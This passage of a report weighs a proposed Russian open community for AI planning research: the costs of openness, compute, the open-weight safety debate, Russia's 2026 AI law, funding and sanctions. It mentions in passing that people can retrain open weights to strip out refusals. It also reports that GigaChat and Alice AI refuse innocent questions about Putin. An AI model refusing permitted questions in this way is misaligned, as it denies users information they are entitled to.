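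The premise is therefore stronger for data and simulators than for ideas. It is strongest for large language models that plan, since outsiders cannot see what the developers trained them on. Publishing the weights would not be enough, because a researcher needs the training data to find out whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had already seen Blocksworld solutions.

A new community would not be the only open project in planning research. The free library stable-worldmodel already gives researchers shared tools. *Towards A Blueprint for Open Science of Foundation Models* (Liu and Xiang) presents rich, interactive virtual worlds as the Institute for Foundation Models' next project and commits the institute to open science. The Kurenkov community will have to offer something these do not, perhaps adaptive agents or a place for Russian-speaking researchers to meet.

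### What happened to earlier collectives

EleutherAI is the best evidence that volunteers can do useful research. Its members built the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights. Few if any comparable models with public weights were larger at the time. But OpenAI had described GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, almost two years earlier, so EleutherAI never came close to the closed laboratories in model size.

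Its most lasting contribution may be Pythia, a family of smaller models from 2023, all trained on the same data in the same order. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) calls it one of the most widely used suites of its kind and mentions studies of how models memorise information and develop new abilities. Pythia was useful as a scientific instrument and didn't need to beat GPT-4. A planning community could aim for something similar with far less money, such as a set of world models of different sizes trained on the same recordings.

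EleutherAI began with volunteers, but companies donated the computing power for its large models, and in 2023 it became a nonprofit institute with paid staff and money from several AI companies. By then one founder, Connor Leahy, had left to start a company, Conjecture, and another, Leo Gao, had joined OpenAI. The institute has kept its principles. When it endorsed the OSI definition, its director, Stella Biderman, told Capacity Media in *Show Your Training Data* that transparency was at the core of its mission.

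More than a thousand researchers joined BigScience, a temporary project that trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. The project showed that a group this large could train such a model, but it needed access to a state computer and relied on a company, Hugging Face, to organise the work.

Marin has had similar help. Google donated the project's early computing power, and a foundation set up by Nvidia head Jensen Huang and his wife provided the chips for the largest run. The project grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year. So the strongest objection to the second premise is that projects volunteers start come to depend on donors and paid engineers if they go on to train large models.

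Routine maintenance may be a bigger problem than research. When Mozilla surveyed developers about their difficulties with open models, 24% named maintenance and updates, 22% a lack of specialist support, and 17% poor performance. Interesting experiments attract volunteers, but somebody also has to answer questions and repair the library whenever a new version of JAX breaks it. The Kurenkov group has some experience with such upkeep from CORL and XLand-MiniGrid. One or two paid maintainers would probably help a small community more than another hundred members.

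### How much computing power planning needs

Language models set a discouraging example. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token of text. Marin's large model uses about 23 billion of its weights for any one token, and the original plan was to train it on 18.75 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (23 \times 10^{9}) \times (18.75 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{24}$$

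This is close to the planned total of $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ reported by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run used eleven Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that it finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. That is about eleven weeks of continuous work, or 1.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $7.5 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the later stages of training.

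Other open developers have needed similar or larger resources. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that an American company's model with 400 billion weights cost about $20 million. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, but the model scored less than half as much as the leading closed model on the index KIberblick used.

Planning with small world models takes much less compute. Even XLand-100B used only about a thirtieth of the chip-hours of Marin's run. Recent advances such as RP1 also came mostly from better scoring and search, and Alrasheed and colleagues could not guide their robot any further with a much larger predictor.

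A result in genetics supports the same conclusion. Open Athena says MarinDNA, a billion-weight model of genetic sequences, is competitive with a model 40 times its size, although training it took almost 2,000 times less computation. A good idea can evidently replace a lot of computing power in some fields, but one success in genetics is weak evidence about planning.

The Kurenkov group's own work is less encouraging. Vintix II may need far more data than it has, which would require much more simulation. Scale may matter a great deal for general agents that can handle many machines, as it did for language models. But a trillion steps of practice did not solve the hardest tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, so more computation alone is not enough there.

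The strongest objection comes from results with general models, outside the field of world models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model not built as a planner, solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks than either classical planner. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that learned DoorKey from a tiny fraction of the experience DreamerV3 needed. If general models keep improving like this, the best planners may come from whoever can afford the largest training runs, and careful work on small world models could prove unnecessary.

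But a community can build a planner around the best open-weight model, which is about three months behind the closed frontier, instead of training such a model itself. This would save it millions of dollars in training costs, though it would still need enough chips to run a model of that size and would depend on companies like Moonshot to keep releasing open-weight models. General language models are also unlikely to replace small world models everywhere, because they generate text too slowly for tasks such as correcting a robot's grip many times a second.

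So the third premise is plausible for learned planners in simulators and for parts of robotics, where an open community can hope to compete with closed laboratories. It is probably false for general agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, though the community can test and adapt models that others have trained.

### Whether open results stay open

Openness is permanent in a limited sense. A file that thousands of people have downloaded will not disappear because its author changes jobs, and the Apache 2.0 licence on XLand-MiniGrid lets anyone keep using and changing the versions already published.

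Future work has no such protection. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish, and later became one of the best-known closed laboratories. Success makes it tempting to stop sharing models, because giving one away means losing revenue once people would pay for it. Investors now value Arcee AI, the company behind the $20 million model, at more than $1 billion, and they will expect a return.

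A developer can also tighten its licence gradually without announcing that it has closed anything, and headlines can still call the release "open". Mistral's terms exclude companies that sell access to models. KIberblick notes that Moonshot requires hosting companies to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3 once their corporate group earns $20 million. Both restrictions protect the developer's income without restricting researchers, which may be a reasonable bargain.

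A community could make it harder to abandon openness later. Members could keep the copyright in their own contributions, so that no single organisation could change the licence for everything. A nonprofit could own the name and the servers. Publishing during the work, as Marin does, also helps, because it leaves little to withhold at the end. These measures don't oblige anyone to start another open project. The Kurenkov community could also end because its founders find other jobs and nobody takes over.

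### The safety dispute

Critics of open release argue that a developer cannot take back weights it has released. A closed laboratory that discovers a dangerous use of its model can change the model on its own servers or cut off the people misusing it. After previewing Large 4, Mistral observed that the model could make cyberattacks easier, and it plans to improve the safeguards over the coming months. But people who run the weights themselves get the improvements only if they install a new version.

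Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about computer security. Such refusals offer limited protection once the weights are public, because people with enough skill and hardware can train a model to stop refusing. Mistral's licence allows further training, as any useful open licence must.

The time lag gives defenders some time to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for computer security, with earlier closed models. Anyone could download a model that matched what closed models could do in this area about half a year earlier. Companies with access to the closed models can use them in the meantime to find and repair weaknesses, but half a year is short for a hospital that seldom updates its computers.

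Defenders of openness reply that secrecy also has risks. Google published the weights of Gemma-2-2B, which let independent researchers find out how the model completes a rhyme. Researchers can study memorisation in Pythia because EleutherAI published much more than the weights. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a family of language models that researchers can trace back to their training data. With a closed model, the public mostly has to rely on tests by the developer or by evaluators to whom the developer has given access.

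They also argue that openness prevents a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone else depends on. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. People with bad intentions get the same freedom, and the defenders have no way to withhold it from them alone. According to Mozilla, the American government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

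The two sides disagree mainly about how much an open model adds to what criminals and hostile states can already do, and whether it helps defenders as much. The question is serious for the most capable language models, and the answer may change with each release. Releasing only a model's weights is the hardest choice to justify, because it gives misusers everything they need but withholds the data that would let outside researchers scrutinize the model most effectively.

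Most of this has little bearing on small research planners. LeWorldModel can push a simulated block towards a target, but it fails almost every time if the background colour changes. Vintix II cannot attempt a task if the machine's controls have the wrong shape. Neither seems likely to make any crime easier. The benefits of scrutiny are greater than for large models, because a university group can afford to retrain a small planner from scratch and check every claim about it. The argument about spreading power is also weaker here, because a planner that works in a grid world gives its owner little control over society.

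A method can be riskier than the model used to test it. A search procedure that helps a simulated arm reach around an obstacle might also help a drone avoid defences or a language-model agent carry out a long attack on a computer network. Publishing a method is as irreversible as publishing weights. But similar methods are already public, so withholding one more would delay a capable developer very little.

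The community would have much more reason for caution if it built its planners around a powerful open-weight language model or released agents that can operate real machines without further training. Those projects would also give it the best chance of attracting members and money. A community whose members share code in public channels will find it hard to stop a release that some of them oppose, so it would be sensible to agree in advance on who may delay a release and on what grounds.

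## Russian law, funding and access to computing power

Russia's first law on large AI models took effect on 1 September 2026, the same month Kurenkov and his colleagues announced their community. A group that publishes small research models can probably ignore most of the law, but funding, chips and foreign sanctions are likely to cause more trouble.

### Whom the law covers

The first draft of Russia's AI law appeared in March 2026 and tried to regulate the whole field, from individual rights to the duties of companies that deploy AI. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, report that Russian lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government criticised it heavily. A narrower bill replaced the draft in June, and President Vladimir Putin signed that bill on 26 July. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026),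 the obligations for developers do not start until 1 March 2027, and the authorities have not yet set any penalties.

The law applies to "large foundation models". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that such a model performs intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a human's or better, and that it must also meet three conditions:

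- It has at least 1 billion parameters, another name for weights.
- It can serve as a basis for creating and refining other software.
- It is useful for a large number of different tasks.

A world model that has learned to push one block across a table does not meet the last two conditions, whatever its size. Vintix II, the Kurenkov group's largest documented agent, has 928 million weights, slightly too few to meet the first condition. A slightly larger successor would meet it, and its status would then depend on the other two conditions, which are vague. Vintix II was trained on 209 tasks and arguably has many uses, but nobody has built other software on it.

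The group's known models therefore seem to fall outside the law, though this is an inference from the law's wording, because neither law firm discusses research agents. A contributor to the Russian forum LINUX.ORG.RU reached the same conclusion about small models in general in *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации»* (2026), but a forum post has no legal authority.

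The community would have less legal freedom if it built a planner around a large open-weight language model. Pepeliaev Group thinks an organisation can become a "developer" by modifying someone else's model. But only a legal entity or a registered sole trader can be a developer, which seems to exclude an informal group of volunteers. Even among organisations, only developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories that bring state support, must secure the model, write operating rules and keep technical documentation.

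Some lighter duties apply more widely. Anyone who offers a large foundation model to users must tell them who owns the rights to its output. As sl.legal reads the law, the model's owner must also make it possible to embed a warning in generated sound, pictures or video. The warning requirement could affect a large world model that predicts future camera images.

### The price of state support

Sovereign and national models must meet the same basic requirements. The developer must be a Russian legal entity in which the Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than half the votes. The model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. It must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

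The two categories differ mainly in how much foreign technology they allow. The figures for computing power come from draft rules of 27 November 2026, described in Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026).

| | National model | Sovereign model |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign components | Allowed under an open licence | The developer must control every stage itself |
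| Training | The developer determines and changes the model's main characteristics | The developer must be able to reproduce the whole process |
| Each computing cluster used (draft) | At least 1 exaflop | At least 4 exaflops |

An exaflop is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations per second. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$, so a national model would need the equivalent of about a thousand H100s and a sovereign one about four thousand. If the rules count more precise arithmetic, both would need several times as many. The Kurenkov group could have collected XLand-100B, its largest dataset, with eight chips.

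The paperwork is cheap by comparison. The Ministry of Digital Development estimates that compliance will cost developers a total of 498 million roubles (about $6 million) over six years. It counts 1,490 potentially affected developers, so the average is roughly $4,000 each. But the 1,490 are the owners of registered Russian software with AI features, and few are likely to train a large model. If only a handful apply, each will pay far more than $4,000.

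Applicants would have to describe their model's architecture and training to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and let the institute send the model unlimited queries on any subject. According to Computerra's *Минцифры предложило открыть госданные для обучения искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the security services would then have to agree before a government commission made the final decision. Officials plan to turn a presidential list of traditional values into a benchmark, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets. It is hard to see how such a test, though reasonable for a chatbot, would work for a model that outputs only the force a robot should apply next.

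Approved developers would get priority for state support and access to non-secret government data. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the government may also reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for their models. Organisations using other models in a reserved area by March 2027 could keep them until September 2032 if the data stays in Russia.

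Copyright may matter more to researchers. From March 2027 developers can train sovereign and national models on works that they obtained lawfully or that anyone can view freely online, without asking the owners. The exception covers only those models, which must be large foundation models, so a world model with 100 million weights is too small to qualify. To train such a model on online video, the community would need permission or another legal basis.

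The requirement that developers can reproduce a sovereign model is narrower than reproducibility in open science, because they have to show the state that they can repeat the training but don't have to let other researchers try. A community that published its data and training code would go further than this requirement, but it would still get no support under the law for a small model.

### Who pays for the research

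Most of the documented money comes from the state or from companies close to it. A grant from the Ministry of Economic Development supports the programme of the AI Research Centre at HSE University in Moscow. The Russian Science Foundation, a state funding body, supported 21 new projects in 2026 at Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow. The president can also set priorities directly through a commission on AI development that he created in February, as Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026) reports.

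Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and the telephone operator MTS lead commercial development. Sber is a state-controlled savings bank that has turned itself into a technology group. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that all four companies depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, and that investors acceptable to the government bought Yandex after the invasion of Ukraine. T-Bank, Kurenkov's former employer, changed owners in a similar way.

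AIRI works closely with Sber. In his interview with Sklyuev, Oseledets described CADENA, a program that one of AIRI's laboratories developed with Sber's AI division to reconstruct an editable computer model of a machine part from a scan. AIRI also collected about 2,000 chains of medical reasoning by having doctors play doctor and patient, and used them to build a system of 16 agents that was in use at SberZdorovye, Sber's health service, in 2025. These projects show cooperation, but how much of AIRI's budget comes from Sber is undocumented.

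Oseledets considers such partnerships scientifically necessary. An archive of industrial data does not show how a specialist weighs constraints or corrects a mistake, so researchers have to work with people who do the job. This is a good argument for contact with companies but a weaker one for letting a single company provide most of the funding, because a sponsor can influence which problems researchers study without asking them to keep anything secret.

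If a Russian community refuses corporate money to stay independent of large technology companies, the most obvious alternative is the state, which has its own priorities and owns a controlling stake in Sber. Running small experiments is the easiest way to avoid depending on either. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Marin's training run, the 50,000 hours used for XLand-100B would cost $250,000, but a world model for one task needs only a small fraction of that.

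The contrast between open researchers and closed companies also fits Russia less well than the United States. Sber and T-Bank publish model weights on Hugging Face, and Yandex released a new model the same month as the community's announcement. These companies keep other models private, but researchers already have several Russian models to study.

### Chips and Chinese models

Export controls prevent Russia from buying advanced Western AI chips legally, and Kuteynikov and Popovets judge that Russian designs are years away. Developers use Chinese chips, Western chips bought before the controls, and Western chips smuggled in through third countries. The total stock is undocumented, which is unsurprising because part of it is illegal.

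Oseledets wants researchers to compensate with compact models, faster calculation and groups of cooperating agents. One example he gave Sklyuev is OCC-RAG, a pair of open-source models that answer questions about a supplied text. He says they match models two to six times their size on such tasks. One has 0.6 billion weights and the other 1.7 billion, so the law's threshold falls between them.

This approach suits small world models better than general agents, so a shortage of chips would push the community towards small world models, where it already has the best chance.

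Russian organisations rely heavily on Chinese language models. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that customers of MTS's cloud used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, eleven times as many as in all of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 261 billion, GLM for 91 billion and Kimi for 81 billion. These add up to 433 billion, so the reported total must be rounded or counted differently. Qwen accounted for 21.2% of token use on Yandex's platform, DeepSeek for 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models for 7.5%.

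Many Russian models are based on Chinese ones too. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of a Qwen model, and T-Bank and MTS also started from Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say the architecture is modelled on DeepSeek's.

This dependence is convenient for a research community, but it doesn't address Oseledets's objection that Russians also need to know how to build such models.

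### Sanctions, conferences and code

American sanctions affect Russian researchers partly because leading machine-learning conferences operate under American law. The United States keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organisations that Americans generally may not do business with. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* treats peer review, editing and publication as services to an author. The conference therefore refuses submissions from anyone on the list or anyone it reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with a listed party.

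Under this rule, NeurIPS considers work from institutions outside the SDN list and does not reject papers because a researcher is Russian. Its 2026 handbook at first linked to a much broader set of restrictions, for which NeurIPS apologised. The organisers describe the corrected policy as consistent with those of the computing societies ACM and IEEE. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the American authorities reversed a broader restriction of their own, a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

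A conference can reject a paper over a listed affiliation even after accepting it. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* describes the case of *cadrille* (2025), a paper on reconstructing computer models of objects from scans, pictures or text. Five reviewers gave it four scores of 8 and one of 6, and on 26 January 2026 ICLR chose it for a talk, which few papers receive. On 18 April the organisers rejected it because it listed an affiliation with RAIRI, an institute under American sanctions.

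Machine Heart relies on a social media post for this account. The timing is plausible, though, because reviewers at such conferences do not see the authors' names or employers, so organisers may notice an affiliation only when they see the final version or a copy the authors have posted elsewhere. Machine Heart also cites a Russian researcher who thinks similar decisions have affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025.

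The Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences (RAIRI) is a different institution from AIRI, despite the similar name. According to GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, eight jurisdictions have sanctioned RAIRI, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. It is not established whether AIRI is also under sanctions. AIRI's researchers have a practical reason to write out their employer's name in full and to check the US sanctions list before every submission.

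AIRI's link with Sber could also cause difficulty. The United States put Sberbank on the SDN list in April 2022, and NeurIPS's rule covers "affiliated" institutions without defining the word. No documented decision treats AIRI as an affiliate of Sber. Russian teams can still publish at the main conferences: the Kurenkov group has published at ICLR and ICML under AIRI's name, and Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to ICLR 2026* lists six papers. Uncertainty about AIRI's status may still discourage foreign co-authors, because a conference would have to reject the whole paper to exclude one author.

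The community could reduce this risk by asking members to state their affiliations before a joint project begins. Researchers can publish preprints without a conference, but preprints bring less recognition to a student who needs a job. Oseledets suggests that Russians organise their own events and invite foreigners when other venues are closed. As an example of continuing cooperation, he notes that AIRI researchers helped organise part of NTIRE 2026, an international competition in image and video processing.

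Code hosting seems safer for now. Since September 2024, a U.S. Treasury order has banned supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services, or with support and cloud services for business-management, design and manufacturing software. Hosting public research code does not obviously fall into any of these categories, and the Treasury kept its permissions for certain internet transactions. Dunnolab's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, both American sites, were still available in May 2026. That is evidence about only one group, and a person or organization on the Treasury's SDN sanctions list could face stricter treatment. Keeping a second copy of everything on a server outside the United States would be a cheap precaution.

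Foreigners can read the code, report faults and suggest changes without belonging to any Russian organisation. But if the community became a legal entity and wanted the status of a national developer, foreigners and Russians with a second passport could not hold a controlling share of the votes. American members would also have to avoid providing services to any sponsor on the SDN list. The community can be more international if it stays informal and seeks no state privileges.

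### Other Russian releases and planners

On 21 September 2026 Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, a language model it trained from scratch. It is a base model, meaning it predicts text but has not been trained further to act as a helpful assistant. Yandex uses it to test design ideas for a future reasoning model whose agents will carry out tasks for users.

Yandex's new open-source model has 80 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at any moment, according to CNews's *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026), which relies on information from the company. The model therefore needs little computation to generate text, but a computer must hold all the weights in memory, which takes about 160 gigabytes at two bytes each. Yandex reports that the model shares the lead with a Qwen base model on olympiad mathematics and beats a larger Nvidia model at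 writing code. Its Apache 2.0 licence is less restrictive than Mistral's licence for Large 4.

Members of Kurenkov's community could turn the released model into a planning agent without paying for the original training. But they would be competing with Yandex, which also wants to build agents and has more engineers and computers than a volunteer group could expect to have.

Researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) are already working on planning for robots. CNews's *Ученые МФТИ повысили качество планирования действий человекоподобных роботов на ПВЗ* (2026) describes their system for controlling humanoid robots in warehouses. The system stores the surroundings as a three-dimensional scene graph, a network of objects linked by relations such as "on" or "next to". When a worker moves a box from a shelf to a trolley, the system updates the link. A language model can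 then use the current arrangement to plan a sequence of actions for a spoken order.

The scene graph works much like the list of facts in classical planning, except that the robot's sensors keep it up to date. This helps with the kitchen that nobody can describe in advance. The graph does not by itself predict the effects of an action, so the quality of the plan still depends on the language model. The MIPT team published the work in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*.

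CADENA, the program from AIRI and Sber, also works in steps, comparing the result of each drawing operation with the scanned part before selecting the next step. Oseledets says it scored 91% for reconstructed volume on a specialised test, against 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for specialised models. Checking after every step resembles model predictive control, but CADENA would be a planner in the narrow sense only if it also compared several possible continuations.

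Other teams have produced tools that planning researchers could use. AIRI and MIPT made MIKASA-Robo, a set of tasks that test different kinds of memory in robots, and Sber's robotics centre developed GreenVLA, a general model for controlling robots. Each team currently reports results on its own tasks, so a shared test of planning across these projects would be a useful first project for the community.

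### How strong Russian AI is

Oseledets told Sklyuev that China is about half a year behind the United States and Russia is a few months behind China. He thinks that Russia could catch up with China by the end of 2027 and that Russian researchers can compete with leading laboratories in every area. He denies that these researchers are isolated but accepts that sanctions often hinder their work.

Outside assessments are much less favourable. In July, bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) concluded that the country had "next to nothing" in sovereign AI. Kuteynikov and Popovets call the layer of Russian foundation models thin. They found that the main models were absent from international rankings and well outside the top ten even in Russian-language rankings. In Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), the researcher Anna Ryzhova writes that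 the Russian state promotes AI ethics at international forums while making foreign chatbots harder to access at home. She reports that both GigaChat and Alice AI refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin.

Yandex trained the model it released in September from scratch, and the model's reported scores are close to those of a Chinese model of modest size. This weakens the claim that Russia has almost nothing of its own, but it does little to show that Russia's best models are only a few months behind the leading ones. If they were, Russia would probably have a model near the best Chinese ones in international rankings, and Russian cloud customers would have less reason to use Qwen.

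Oseledets heads an institute that needs sponsors and students, so he has a reason to be optimistic, but his forecast is specific enough to check at the end of 2027. Kurenkov's community does not depend on the forecast coming true, because researchers can test a new way of scoring plans on a small world model, or attach it to a Chinese language model, even if Russia has no comparable model.
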